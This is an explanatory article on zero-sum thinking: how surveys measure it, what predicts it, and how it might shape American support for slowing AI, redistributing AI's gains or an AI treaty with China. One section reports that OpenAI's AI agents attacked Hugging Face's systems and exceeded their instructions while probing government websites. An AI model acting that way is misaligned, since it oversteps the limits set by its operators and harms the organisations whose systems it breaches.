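# Zero-sum thinking and public support for AI restraint and international AI cooperation

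## What zero-sum beliefs are and which AI policies they may affect

Zero-sum thinking is the tendency to see one party's gain as another party's loss. The phrase comes from game theory, the mathematical study of how people choose when the result also depends on other people's choices. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have since used it to describe how ordinary people think about immigration, trade, wages, race, international politics and now artificial intelligence (AI). Politicians and companies disagree about whether to slow AI development, who should receive the money AI earns, and whether the United States and China could agree on limits. People on several sides of these disputes reason in zero-sum terms.

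### Zero-sum games and zero-sum beliefs

A game is zero-sum when the players' gains and losses add up to zero however they play it. Two sisters who must divide an inheritance of $1,000 are in such a game. If the elder takes $600, she gets $100 more than an equal split would give her, and the younger gets $100 less. No way of dividing the money gives both sisters more than an equal split.

Suppose instead that the elder sister sells her old bicycle to the younger. The elder would accept anything above $60, and the younger would pay up to $100. At a price of $80, each gains $20. At any price *p* between $60 and $100, the seller gains *p* − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − *p*, so together they gain $40. The trade is positive-sum because it raises the sisters' total. A court fight over the inheritance would be negative-sum because lawyers' fees would reduce that total.

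The bicycle sale also has a zero-sum element, since each dollar added to the price goes from the buyer to the seller. The psychologists Davidai and Tepper (2023) observe in their research review, *The psychology of zero-sum beliefs*, that many situations mix the two elements in this way. They define a zero-sum belief as the subjective belief that one party's gains inevitably come at other parties' expense, whatever the real distribution of resources. Such a belief can be right, as it is about the inheritance, or wrong, as it is about the bicycle sale.

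People can lose out by wrongly seeing a situation as zero-sum or by wrongly seeing it as one where everyone can gain. If the younger sister is convinced that the elder is selling only to cheat her, she will refuse to pay $80 for a bicycle worth $100 to her. An heir who believes everyone can gain when a fixed sum is divided may sign away part of her share. Davidai and Tepper study the belief separately from the facts because the structure of a situation determines how people should behave in it, while their beliefs about it determine how they do behave.

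Researchers have observed this mistake in simple settings. In one experiment that Davidai and Tepper describe, participants looked at the grades a class had received so far and predicted the next one. After seeing many high grades, they expected a lower one, even though nothing limited the number of high grades. In other experiments, participants tended to think that buyers were less likely than sellers to benefit from ordinary purchases. The grading result is clearer evidence of error because the experimenters set the rules and knew that one student's grade did not lower another's, whereas real buyers sometimes get a bad deal, so some suspicion of sellers is reasonable.

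### From the image of limited good to general and specific beliefs

The idea that a whole community might think this way goes back to the anthropologist George Foster, who worked in rural Mexico. According to Harvard's *Why are we so divided?*, a university news article on newer research, Foster proposed in the 1960s that certain societies hold an "image of limited good", a firm belief that wealth and other resources are finite. If the total cannot grow, a neighbour who becomes richer must have made somebody else poorer. People who reason this way about land will mostly be right in a village where every field already has an owner and the harvest stays about the same from year to year. Foster's hypothesis covered desirable things in general, not only land.

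Foster was describing an outlook that a society shares, which doesn't explain how its members differ from one another. To study those differences, the economists Sahil Chinoy and Stefanie Stantcheva, with co-authors, surveyed more than 20,000 Americans about gains and losses in four areas (race, immigration, trade, and rich versus poor). They looked for what Stantcheva, in the Harvard article, called "the general tendency to think in zero-sum terms".

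A general zero-sum belief is a tendency to see social and economic life as zero-sum. A domain-specific zero-sum belief concerns one relationship, such as trade between two countries or pay within a company. Researchers measure specific beliefs with statements like "A stronger Chinese economy means a weaker US economy" or "The push to increase business profits will inevitably hurt wages", both of which Davidai and Tepper reproduce. A person can agree with one of these statements and not the other. For example, a manufacturer who blames Chinese growth for lost orders may still believe that what is good for the firm is good for its staff.

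It is unclear how general and specific zero-sum beliefs are connected. A general outlook may be the sum of many particular beliefs, or it may come first and lead people to notice what is zero-sum in each new situation. Davidai and Tepper allow that each may influence the other. Chinoy and co-authors found that zero-sum beliefs about trade, immigration and race tend to go together, which fits all of these accounts. Other findings suggest that a particular belief can matter, or change, on its own. Zero-sum beliefs about race predict people's attitudes to discrimination better than general zero-sum beliefs do. When men perceive more discrimination against men, they become more inclined to think that women gain at men's expense, but their general view of society does not change. If the same is true of AI, a person's score on a general measure of zero-sum thinking may be a poor guide to whether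 that person sees AI as a contest, and against whom.

### The dispute over AI in autumn 2026

The American argument about slowing AI grew out of a security incident reported in July 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. By the end of that month OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were backing a petition in which 1,224 AI workers asked for regulation to "pace the frontier", according to Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* (2026). In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), urged companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve their models more slowly, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching government websites, and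 within hours it stopped training its latest models. It would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", Condon (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. OpenAI also held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026), in the Associated Press story *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. President Donald Trump objected that China would gain, and said he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC13 Houston. Later in September he agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but added that the United States would not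 be "putting on brakes". On 29 September he gathered the industry's leaders at the White House, where the terms were that they would press ahead, project optimism and police themselves, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. On 30 November ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that Anthropic had also delayed training.

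### Three policies and three pairings

Zero-sum beliefs could affect public support for three kinds of AI policy. AI restraint means deliberately slowing, pausing, capping or banning some AI development, and these steps differ greatly in size. Amodei wants developers to take longer over safety, but he writes that pacing does not mean halting model training. OpenAI did pause training in September, but it planned to resume once it had additional safeguards. Somebody could support both and still reject a permanent ban. The reasons for restraint vary too. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model might reach the company's "Critical" level of skill at cyberattacks. Neither reason concerns who gains at whose expense, and a person can want to slow AI only because they fear accidents.

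Redistributing AI's gains means using taxes, public payments or shared ownership to spread the money that companies earn by building or using AI. A treaty with a rival state, most obviously China, would bind that state and the United States to limits that both accept. Amodei lists global coordination as the third step of a three-step plan and warns that verifying compliance will be hard. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over concerns about AI, hopes for "mutual slowing" by the two countries. He told NBC that otherwise "we risk running the same race with China".

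People may see any of these policies as one side's win and another's loss, depending on which two sides they have in mind. Most of the argument is about workers and owners, humans and machines, or one's own country and a rival. Americans' priorities in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC involved all three pairs. About eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect the country's workforce, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Slightly under half called competing with China extremely or very important.

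In the first pairing, workers are people who live by their wages, and owners are the people and companies that profit from AI systems. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota whom the Associated Press interviewed about the poll, imagined self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock. If a haulage company replaced Theusch with such a truck and kept the saved wages, its gain would be his loss. If cheaper haulage also lowered prices for everyone, the total could rise, but Theusch could still end up worse off. A positive-sum change raises the sum of what the parties have but does not guarantee that each of them gains, so a worker can be right to expect to lose from AI even if AI is not zero-sum.

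Theusch's self-driving truck fits the pairing of humans and machines equally well, since a machine does what a person used to do. A truck earns no money for itself, so "gain" here has to mean that machines become more capable or powerful compared with people. The pairing also covers who has control. Theusch brought up the film *Terminator*, in which, as he put it, "the robots came back and killed everybody". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, express a milder version of this worry in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. They think it imperative to keep building smarter AI because it helps people, but they also want limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes "relative to people". On this view, AI benefits humans up to a point, beyond which its growth comes at their expense. Altman and Brockman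 look at AI through commercial, national and human lenses, which nearly match the three pairings. The difference is that their commercial lens is about competition between companies, while Theusch is concerned about his job.

Trump had in mind the pairing of one's own country and a rival. "Whoever wins AI wins" describes a race with a single prize, in which relative gains matter, meaning what one side gains compared with its rival. Amodei (2026) accepts part of this reasoning, insisting in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that authoritarian states must not build AI first. According to a passage from the same essay, reproduced in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Anthropic put off pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, at a time when American companies were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead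 of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept going, a six-week delay across the whole American industry would use up roughly a tenth to a quarter of a lead that size.

Amodei nonetheless wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. That combination makes most sense if some outcomes, such as AI agents operating out of control across the internet, would hurt both countries. Trump's agreement with Xi to share information on AI dangers seems to reflect the same idea, so even the president's position is not purely zero-sum. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, rejected the logic of the race, telling the Associated Press that she did not see why China's work on AI should stop Americans from being "more humane about it".

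No known study has measured both general zero-sum belief and support for an AI pause or treaty, so the table below contains deductions rather than findings. Each entry gives the conclusion a person would probably reach if they held a zero-sum belief about one pairing and considered nothing else.

| Policy | Workers and owners | Humans and machines | One's own country and a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
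| Slowing or pausing AI | Support: owners have less chance to profit at workers' expense | Support: people keep more control | Oppose: the rival gains whatever lead the country gives up |
| Redistributing AI's gains | Support: workers get back what owners took | No clear effect, since machines own nothing | Oppose if the taxes slow the country's own companies |
| A treaty with a rival state | No clear effect | Support: people in both countries keep more control | Oppose if the rival seems to get the better deal |

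A pause thus looks attractive to somebody thinking about workers or machines, but like a loss to somebody thinking about China. One person can hold all of these beliefs. A truck driver who fears for his job and thinks that China gains whatever America gives up has a reason to support the pause and a reason to oppose it. Knowing that he tends to see life as zero-sum does not help predict which reason will matter more to him.

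The treaty entry for a rival country is conditional because a strictly zero-sum thinker should not mind a treaty that slows both countries equally. The gap stays the same, so neither country gains on the other. Opposing an equal treaty therefore requires some further belief. Davidai and Tepper report that people tend to think other countries gain at their own country's expense but not the reverse. Someone with that view could focus mainly on what China gains from equal limits. Opponents may also expect China to sign the treaty and then keep building in secret.

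## How surveys measure zero-sum beliefs

In *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (2026), Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues surveyed about 20,400 US residents in seven waves between October 2020 and July 2023. They turned each person's answers to four statements into a score between 0 and 1, called the zero-sum index.

### Four statements and one score

An online survey company invited the participants and rewarded them with cash, shopping points or air miles. The sample resembles the country fairly well in age, gender and race, but it is better educated, with 48% holding a four-year degree compared with 35% of the population, as Chinoy and colleagues report in their supplemental appendix. For each statement, respondents chose one of five answers, from "strongly disagree" (1 point) to "strongly agree" (5 points). The table summarizes each statement and lists its weight in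 the index and the party whose supporters agreed with it more.

| Domain | Gist of the statement | Weight | Who agreed more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic | If one ethnic group gets richer, other groups in the country generally pay for it | 0.55 | Democrats |
| Citizenship | If people without US citizenship do better, citizens generally pay for it | 0.40 | Republicans |
| Trade | If one country earns more from trade, the other generally earns less | 0.52 | Democrats |
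| Income | If one income class gets wealthier, other classes usually pay for it | 0.52 | Democrats |

Combining the answers makes sense only if they are related. Researchers usually check this with the correlation, which is 0 when two answers are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly. The correlations for the six pairs of statements range from 0.29 (citizenship and income) to 0.57 (ethnic and income), so a person who agrees with one statement is more likely, but far from certain, to agree with the others.

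Principal component analysis condenses several measurements into fewer. Here, it finds the weighted combination of the four answers that preserves as much of the variation among respondents as possible. The combination's eigenvalue is the amount of variation it captures, with each answer contributing one unit to the total. The eigenvalue would be 1 if the four answers were unrelated and 4 if they were perfectly correlated. Chinoy and colleagues found 2.30, so a single number captures 57.5% of the variation in the answers. The next-best combination captures 0.77 units, less than one answer contributes.

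The weights, or loadings, run from 0.40 to 0.55. All four are positive, so agreeing more with any statement raises the score, and the citizenship statement has the smallest weight. Chinoy and colleagues conclude that one underlying outlook shapes all four answers. That is a reasonable reading, but the method only detects that the answers are correlated, and it would produce the same pattern if some respondents tended to agree with any statement.

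Weighting the four statements equally makes the index easier to follow, and the researchers report that it gives virtually identical estimates. A respondent who agrees with the ethnic statement (4), disagrees with the citizenship statement (2), takes no side on trade (3) and strongly agrees about income (5) has an average answer of 14 ÷ 4 = 3.5. Subtracting the lowest possible answer and dividing by the range of possible answers converts this to a score between 0 and 1, in this case (3.5 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.625. With the weights in the table, the score would be about 0.65, assuming that answers to all four statements vary by similar amounts. The average respondent scores 0.51, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, is 0.21. The respondent in this example is therefore about half a standard deviation more zero-sum than average.

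Suppose a researcher uses the index to predict who wants higher taxes on the rich. Strongly agreeing that one class gets wealthy at the others' expense is already close to an opinion about taxing the rich, so the researcher would partly be predicting an opinion from itself. If the researcher drops the income statement to avoid this, the respondent's average is (4 + 2 + 3) ÷ 3 = 3 and the score is 0.5. That is also the average for the whole sample on the three-statement version, so a respondent who looked fairly zero-sum on the full index now looks ordinary.

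Chinoy and colleagues made this check for the policies that overlap with a statement. The links between the index and people's policy views roughly halved but remained positive and statistically significant. Overlap probably explains part of the drop, and the shorter index being less precise may explain another part. Cronbach's alpha, a common gauge of how consistently a set of questions measures one thing, falls from 0.75 for the four statements to 0.67 without the income statement.

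A high score on the index also doesn't show whether a person holds zero-sum or negative-sum beliefs, however the items are weighted, because Chinoy and colleagues use "zero-sum thinking" for both. The income statement doesn't specify which class is getting wealthier. Chinoy and colleagues read it as the rich gaining from the poor, but a respondent might be thinking of welfare payments that cost the middle class money.

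### Habitual agreement, party and real money

Agreeing with any of the four statements raises the score, and some people agree with almost any survey statement. A respondent who ticked "agree" four times without reading would score 0.75. To test for this, the researchers asked people in the last two waves to choose between pairs of opposing statements, with no middle option. In one pair, the choice was between saying that the rich mostly made their wealth without taking it from others and saying that they mostly took it.

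The two versions agree fairly well. Among 5,337 people, a difference of 0.10 on the original index went with a difference of about 0.07 on the new one. The eigenvalue fell from 2.30 to 2.01, as one would expect if a habit of agreeing with statements had produced a little of the original correlation between answers, although the wording and answer options had changed too. The researchers also removed everyone who showed any sign of inattention, such as missing a trap hidden in the instructions. This excluded 52% of the sample and lowered the average score to 0.47 and the eigenvalue to 2.12. Careless answers therefore seem to inflate the scores somewhat, but careful respondents' answers still correlate with one another.

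Stantcheva told the policy organisation EIG (2026) that zero-sum thinking in general has "no clear political bias", because Democrats are more zero-sum on some subjects and Republicans on others. Both parties contain many people at every score level, which supports her claim, but the party averages support it less well. Among people of similar age, income, education and race, strong Democrats score about 0.06 higher than independents, more than a quarter of a standard deviation, while strong Republicans score about the same as independents. Democrats' higher average depends partly on which subjects the researchers chose, since Democrats agree more than Republicans with three of the four statements. The gap would probably have been smaller with two statements about foreigners instead of one.

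People can also say things in a survey that they don't believe, so in the final wave, with nearly 3,000 respondents, Chinoy and colleagues attached money to some answers. They offered entry into a $1,000 lottery for guessing whether an academic study had found that some, or none, of the income growth of the richest 1% came at the expense of the poorest half. About 85% correctly chose "some", and they scored 0.10 higher on the index than the rest. Respondents could also give part of another possible $1,000 prize to three racial justice organisations, and the half who did scored about 0.03 higher. The 80% who backed a petition to Congress for higher taxes on high earners scored about 0.12 higher than those who refused.

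These checks show that the index is related to what people do as well as what they say, but they cover only a narrow part of the index. The lottery question closely resembles the income statement, and backing the petition was free and anonymous. Donating meant giving up real money, at least for lottery winners, but it has the weakest link to the index. None of the three checks involved a foreign country, so they give little evidence on whether the trade statement reflects a settled belief about rivals such as China.

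### The World Values Survey and the 37-nation scale

Many surveys do not have room for four statements. The World Values Survey uses a single question, in which respondents place themselves on a ten-point scale between "People can only get rich at the expense of others" and the view that wealth can grow until there is enough for everyone. About 192,000 people in 72 countries have answered it.

Chinoy and colleagues put the same question to 8,801 of their American respondents and found a correlation of 0.18 with the index. This is statistically significant, and the researchers consider the question a reasonable measure for worldwide comparisons. But the correlation is low. The question and the index share about 3% of their variation (0.18 squared), and any two of the index's four statements correlate more strongly with each other than the question does with the index. Some of this weakness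 comes from the different answer format and the noise in any single question. The rest presumably arises because the question is only about getting rich. A pollster who added it to a survey on AI would learn something about attitudes to wealth but little about attitudes to foreigners or rival states.

The psychologists Joanna Różycka-Tran, Paweł Boski and Bogdan Wojciszke instead asked about life in general. They treat belief in a zero-sum game as a social axiom, a broad assumption about how the social world works that guides daily life. Dolan (2015) reports that they developed their scale with more than 1,000 Poles and then gave it to about 6,000 people in 37 nations. An abstract by Boski, Różycka and Wojciszke, in *Wiara w gre o sumie zerowej jako aksjomat spoleczny*, describes the samples as students. A national average on this scale is therefore an average for that country's students,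 who are easier to compare across countries than whole populations but are younger and better educated.

Answers to a scale's statements may correlate across individuals but not across national averages, in which case a country's score would mean something different from a person's. Różycka-Tran, Alessandri and colleagues (2018), in *A test of construct isomorphism of the Belief in a Zero-Sum Game*, examined this in 43 nations and found the same structure at both levels. The Belief in a Zero-Sum Game scale therefore has better support for comparing countries than the World Values Survey question does, but none of its statements concern a particular rival.

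### One outlook or many beliefs

Adding up answers about trade, race and income assumes that people have a general zero-sum outlook. Andrews Fearon and Götz (2024), in *The zero-sum mindset*, agree with Stantcheva that they do. Their evidence comes from more than 10,000 participants in six countries, according to UBC Psychology's *New research*, and they found that this mindset stifles cooperation even when everyone would benefit from it.

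In *A Constant Competition*, the political scientist Alex Tolkin combined three general statements, adapted from the 37-nation scale, with one statement each on the economy, trade and racial discrimination. The average correlation between the six answers was 0.44 in one study and 0.51 in another, with alphas of 0.83 and 0.87. People who scored high also tended to see a range of policies, from taxes to college admissions, as zero-sum.

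In Tolkin's experiment, participants who had just written at least 20 words about a memorable sports win or loss scored about a sixth of a standard deviation higher on a zero-sum scale than those who had written about their previous day or about a happy or sad event. Scores seem to reflect both a lasting outlook and whatever the person has just been thinking about. Opening a poll with several questions about the race with China might therefore raise respondents' zero-sum scores.

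One argument for domain-specific measures is that the choice of measure changes who counts as zero-sum. Earlier studies of race and gender found that white people and men hold stronger zero-sum beliefs than Black people and women, especially when they feel that their own group suffers discrimination. Chinoy and colleagues found the reverse for race, with Black respondents scoring clearly higher than white ones. Both findings can be right, because much of the earlier research concerned whether gains for Black people or women come at the expense of white people or men, which threatens the group in the stronger position. The ethnic statement in the index doesn't specify which group gains or loses, so a Black respondent can agree with it while thinking of what white Americans gained from slavery.

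Answers to a zero-sum statement depend on which side it describes as losing, even when the two sides are the same. In *The psychology of asymmetric zero-sum beliefs*, Roberts and Davidai (2022) found that people tend to see others' gains as their own losses but not their own gains as others' losses, although the two beliefs are logically equivalent. This pattern extends beyond relations between countries to negotiations, party politics and the workplace. Because of this asymmetry, Tolkin left the groups unnamed in the six-item scale. In Chinoy and colleagues' index, only the citizenship statement names both sides and asks about a loss in just one direction, which may be why it fits the others least well and why Republicans agree with it more.

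The clearest evidence that zero-sum beliefs about identity and economics are separate comes from a study of the 2024 presidential election. In *Zero-sum social identity, not zero-sum economic beliefs, explain voting preference*, Khan, Hei and colleagues asked about 122 people on Prolific, an online recruitment platform, how far they believed eleven zero-sum statements. Eight statements, on subjects such as racial minorities and white people, formed one cluster, and two about the rich and the poor formed another. The correlation between the clusters was −0.01, so a person's economic answers did not help predict their identity answers. The remaining statement, about winning and losing in general, was equally associated with both clusters.

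Respondents' party predicted their answers to all eight identity statements and to none of the others. After controlling for political ideology, Khan and colleagues found that people with stronger identity-based beliefs were more likely to have voted for Donald Trump than for Kamala Harris. Economic beliefs made no significant difference. However, only 101 people in the sample had voted for either candidate, and the economic cluster consists of two statements with an alpha of 0.65, so the study could easily have missed differences that a survey of 20,000 would detect. One passage of the paper also swaps the names of the two clusters, although the later tables make clear which is which.

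The wording of the statements may account for much of the difference between this study and the index. Answers correlate fairly well when the statements don't name groups, as in three of Chinoy and colleagues' statements and all of Tolkin's. When a statement names a minority as the winner and a majority as the loser, people's feelings about those groups affect their answers, and the answers differ by party. A general measure and a specific one can therefore both be sound and give different results for the same person.

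Davidai and Tepper describe a finding that general zero-sum beliefs predict hostility towards political opponents, apparently through the specific belief that the relationship between the two parties is zero-sum. If AI opinion works similarly, a high score on the index would affect a person's view of a treaty mainly when that person also sees the contest with China as zero-sum. A survey would need both the index and a question about China to test whether a general outlook leads people to see that contest as zero-sum, and whether that belief then affects their view of a treaty.

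### What statements about AI could look like

The statements below illustrate how a researcher might measure zero-sum beliefs about the three pairings. They have not been through any of the tests described above. Each follows the form of Chinoy and colleagues' statements, with five possible answers, and each appears in both directions because Roberts and Davidai found an asymmetry.

| Pairing | One direction | Opposite direction |
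|---|---|---|
| Workers and owners | If the companies that own AI systems earn more from them, this generally comes at the expense of workers. | If workers earn more because of AI, this generally comes at the expense of the companies that own it. |
| Humans and machines | If AI systems gain more control over decisions, people generally lose control. | If people tighten their control over AI systems, the systems generally become less capable. |
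| One's own country and a rival | If China does better in AI, this generally comes at the expense of the United States. | If the United States does better in AI, this generally comes at the expense of China. |

None of the statements mentions a pause, a tax or a treaty, which keeps the belief as separate as possible from the policy opinion. Some overlap would remain, particularly for humans and machines, where a person may agree out of fear that AI is dangerous. A survey would need a separate question about danger to distinguish that fear from zero-sum belief. It would also need the four original statements, and it should vary the order of the question blocks, as Chinoy and colleagues did.

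Asking whether each country's success hurts the other would help most with questions about China. Suppose a respondent strongly agrees that Chinese success in AI hurts the United States (5) but disagrees that American success hurts China (2). These answers reflect suspicion of China more than a belief that the contest is zero-sum. A researcher who had asked only about Chinese success would have recorded a 5, which looks like strong zero-sum belief.

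## What makes people think in zero-sum terms

Some Americans agree with almost every zero-sum statement a researcher puts to them and others with almost none, and part of the difference follows age, race and income. In the survey behind the zero-sum index, Chinoy and colleagues found that younger people scored higher than older people, and households earning under $25,000 scored higher than better-off households. Black respondents averaged 0.58 and white respondents 0.50, while Asian Americans scored lowest of the racial groups. People with more education generally scored lower, although those with postgraduate degrees scored somewhat higher, a result that was less robust. Republicans scored below Democrats on average. Averages differed little by state, with Utah the lowest and Missouri, New York and Delaware the highest.

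Age, gender, income, education, party and race together account for only about 11% of the variation in respondents' scores, so Chinoy and colleagues also looked at each respondent's family history.

### Family history

Respondents rated their household's income against that of other families, from "far below average" (1) to "far above average" (5). They did the same for the households in which they, their father and their paternal grandfather grew up. The difference between two ratings is the number of steps the family rose or fell. Respondents also reported where their parents and grandparents were born, and whether any ancestor had been enslaved. The table gives the difference in the index associated with each experience, among people of similar age, gender, education, party, race and state of residence.

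| Experience | Difference in index |
|---|---|
| Respondent's household is one step above their parents' | −0.022 |
| Parents' household was one step above the grandparents' | −0.024 |
| Grandparents' household was one step above the great-grandparents' | −0.019 |
| Respondent immigrated to the United States | −0.041 |
| A parent immigrated | −0.029 |
| A grandparent immigrated | About 0 |
| Black respondent reports an enslaved ancestor | +0.020 |
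| White respondent reports an enslaved ancestor | +0.144 |

One step up the income ladder makes little difference. But someone whose family rose one step in each of three generations would score about 0.065 lower on zero-sum thinking than someone whose family stayed in place, a gap of nearly a third of a standard deviation. Only upward moves seem to matter, since respondents whose families had moved down were not significantly more zero-sum. Chinoy and colleagues do not explain this asymmetry.

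Their models use fixed effects, which give each group its own baseline, so the models compare people only with others in the same group. A model with state fixed effects, for example, compares Texans with Texans, so a difference between the economies of Texas and Ohio cannot produce the result. The gap between Black and white respondents was 0.048 among people of similar age, income, education and party, and 0.047 when the researchers compared only people born in the same town, so differences in where Black and white Americans come from do not explain it.

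Fixed effects cannot remove differences between families in the same state and racial group, and families were not randomly assigned to rise or fall. Parents who did not see other people's success as a threat may have cooperated more, earned more as a result and passed on both the money and the outlook. People's worldview may also affect how they remember their grandparents' income, but upward mobility still went with a lower zero-sum score when the researchers used ancestors' occupations instead. Among immigrants, a less zero-sum outlook may have been a reason for emigrating, since people who expect to gain from moving are more likely to move.

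Evidence about places helps a little with that difficulty. Respondents whose grandparents grew up in counties with many immigrants between 1860 and 1920 were less zero-sum, even if the grandparents were not immigrants themselves. This fits the idea that neighbours picked up the newcomers' outlook, but the difference is small. A county immigrant share 10 percentage points higher went with a zero-sum score only 0.004 lower. Immigration to the counties where respondents themselves grew up shows no such link, but slavery in those counties is linked to more zero-sum thinking. People raised in a county where half the population was enslaved in 1860 score about 0.017 higher than people raised where nobody was, whether or not they report an enslaved ancestor.

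Slavery is close to purely zero-sum, since the enslaver takes what the enslaved person produces. Surprisingly, the link between reporting an enslaved ancestor and thinking in zero-sum terms is seven times as strong among white respondents as among Black ones. Chinoy and colleagues suggest that racism after slavery affected all Black Americans, so having an enslaved ancestor makes less difference among them. Also, 44% of Black respondents did not know whether they had an enslaved ancestor, and the researchers counted them as having none, which probably shrinks the estimate for this group.

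Careless answering may partly explain the figure for white respondents. The later survey waves listed six kinds of enslavement, and nearly 5% of respondents said that the wartime internment of Japanese Americans applied to their ancestors, though Japanese Americans make up less than 1% of the population. People who tend to say yes to every question would report enslaved ancestors and also score high on the zero-sum index. The main results hold among attentive respondents alone, so carelessness cannot explain the whole link, but 0.144 is probably too high.

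### Growth in childhood, age and generation

Chinoy and colleagues suggest that younger Americans score higher on zero-sum thinking because they grew up when incomes were rising more slowly. Before 1970, the incomes of the poorer half of Americans grew by between 12% and 88% a decade. Since then, the change per decade has ranged from a 5% fall to a 14% rise. People raised in a period of slow growth have more reason to think that one family's raise comes at another's expense.

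American data alone cannot test this, because everybody born in 1950 is both old and a child of the boom. The World Values Survey, which put its question about getting rich to people in 72 countries, makes a test possible, because countries boomed and stagnated at different times. For 91,029 people the researchers estimated

zero-sum belief = country-and-wave baseline + birth-year baseline + β × growth + controls for age and gender,

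where growth is the average yearly growth of the country's income per person during the respondent's first 20 years. They found β = −0.372, with a standard error (the margin of statistical uncertainty) of 0.099. One extra percentage point of growth a year therefore goes with a score 0.0037 lower on a 0-to-1 scale. Even five extra points, roughly the difference between a stagnant economy and a fast-growing one, would lower the score by less than 0.02.

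The country-and-wave baseline accounts for whatever people interviewed in the same country at the same time have in common, such as a national habit of suspicion or a recession that year. The birth-year baseline accounts for anything that affected one generation across the world. Neither accounts for events that coincided with growth for particular generations in particular countries, such as the end of a war or the building of schools. These events could themselves have made people less zero-sum, so the estimate is still an association, as is the American comparison of old and young, though it rules out more alternative explanations.

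People may also think in less zero-sum terms as they age. In *Zero-Sum Beliefs Across Age and Generations*, Vazquez-Olivieri, Kricheli-Katz and Keysar (2025) first compared 337 people aged 18 to 30 with 331 aged 65 to 80. On the seven-point Belief in a Zero-Sum Game scale, the younger group averaged 4.39 and the older group 3.52, a gap of nearly 0.9 standard deviations. The older group was 97% white and the younger group 64%, but the racial differences in Chinoy and colleagues' data are much too small to explain the gap.

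Participants also read about a company that rates employees against expectations rather than against each other, so that everybody could in principle earn a bonus. Younger people rated how zero-sum this was at 3.85 out of 7, and older people at 3.53. In a second experiment, some participants read about a company that ranks its employees against one another, which is zero-sum. Older and younger people gave this similar ratings (5.68 and 5.89), so older people still noticed competition when it was there.

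Financial hardship and hopefulness explain at most part of why older people think in less zero-sum terms than younger people. Vazquez-Olivieri and colleagues found that older people reported less trouble paying their bills and a more hopeful outlook, and both were associated with lower zero-sum scores. Young people worth $100,000 or more scored 3.57, about the same as older people. However, age still predicted scores in a model that included hardship and hopefulness. Slower thinking does not seem to explain the gap. Older participants took about 50% longer to join numbered circles in order, a standard test of mental speed, but their results on such tests did not predict their general zero-sum beliefs. Knowing more win-win examples does not explain it either, because when the researchers paid people 25 cents for each good example of someone getting richer at nobody's expense, older and younger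 participants both came up with about one.

To separate ageing from generation, the team used answers from 207,171 people in World Values Survey rounds about two decades apart. They concluded that both matter: people become less zero-sum as they age, and today's older generation is less zero-sum than today's young. The survey interviews new people each time, so it doesn't show how the same individuals change. Age is also just survey year minus birth year, so separating the effects of the three requires an assumption about how the times affected everyone. Vazquez-Olivieri told UChicago News' *Listen to grandma—life’s not a zero-sum game* that a person who is zero-sum now "should become less zero-sum". If stagnation in childhood were the whole explanation, that person would not change.

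### Threat, scarcity and too little thought

The same person can see one situation as zero-sum but not another, and ancestry and childhood cannot explain the difference. Davidai and Tepper sort the immediate causes into feeling threatened, believing resources are scarce, and not thinking the situation through.

Americans often believe that China gains at the expense of the United States, but they are less inclined to believe that it gains at the expense of countries in which they have no stake. In an experiment on the role of threat, participants became less likely to see US-China relations as zero-sum when researchers affirmed to them that the United States had the advantage.

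A feeling of scarcity seems to be enough to strengthen zero-sum thinking. When researchers prompted people to compare themselves with others who had done better financially, those people expressed stronger zero-sum beliefs about success, even though the comparison took no money from anyone. A related error is the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to be done. Someone who believes this will conclude that every job an immigrant takes is one a citizen loses.

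People often assume that company profits come at society's expense. In the experiment on deliberation, participants were less likely to think so after researchers prompted them to consider how companies and customers respond to each other over repeated dealings, with profits paying for cheaper or better products. People with economics training are also less zero-sum about trade and immigration. This is weaker evidence that deliberation reduces zero-sum thinking, because students who are already less zero-sum may be more likely to choose economics.

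In practice these causes overlap. News of redundancies at a rival firm can make an employee feel threatened and see jobs as scarce, and a frightened person may not stop to think. Davidai and Tepper suspect that zero-sum beliefs are most likely when several causes coincide. The overlap also makes it hard to tell which cause produced a given result.

### Why a fair sale can look like a loss

People miss mutual gains even in ordinary shopping, where there is little threat or scarcity. In *Win–Win Denial*, Johnson, Zhang and Keil (2021) asked participants whether each party to a simple purchase ended up better or worse off. Participants rated a woman who paid $8 for a bottle of olive oil at 0.51 and the shopkeeper at 1.61, where positive numbers mean better off. For a $33,000 Toyota, they rated the buyer at −0.02 and the dealer at 3.09. On average, then, they judged that the man gained nothing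 from a car he had chosen to buy. Still, 52% rated the Toyota sale as good for both sides, while 40% thought that only the dealer had gained.

Two further results help to explain the mistake. Davidai and Tepper report from the same research that observers are less inclined to see a winner and a loser when people barter instead of using money. Observers may be counting money as if it were wealth itself, noticing the dealer's extra $33,000 but not seeing the buyer's new car as an equal gain. People also see less of a contest when a researcher prompts them to consider that buyers and sellers want different things. Without the prompt, they seem to forget that the buyer bought the car because it was worth more to him than the money.

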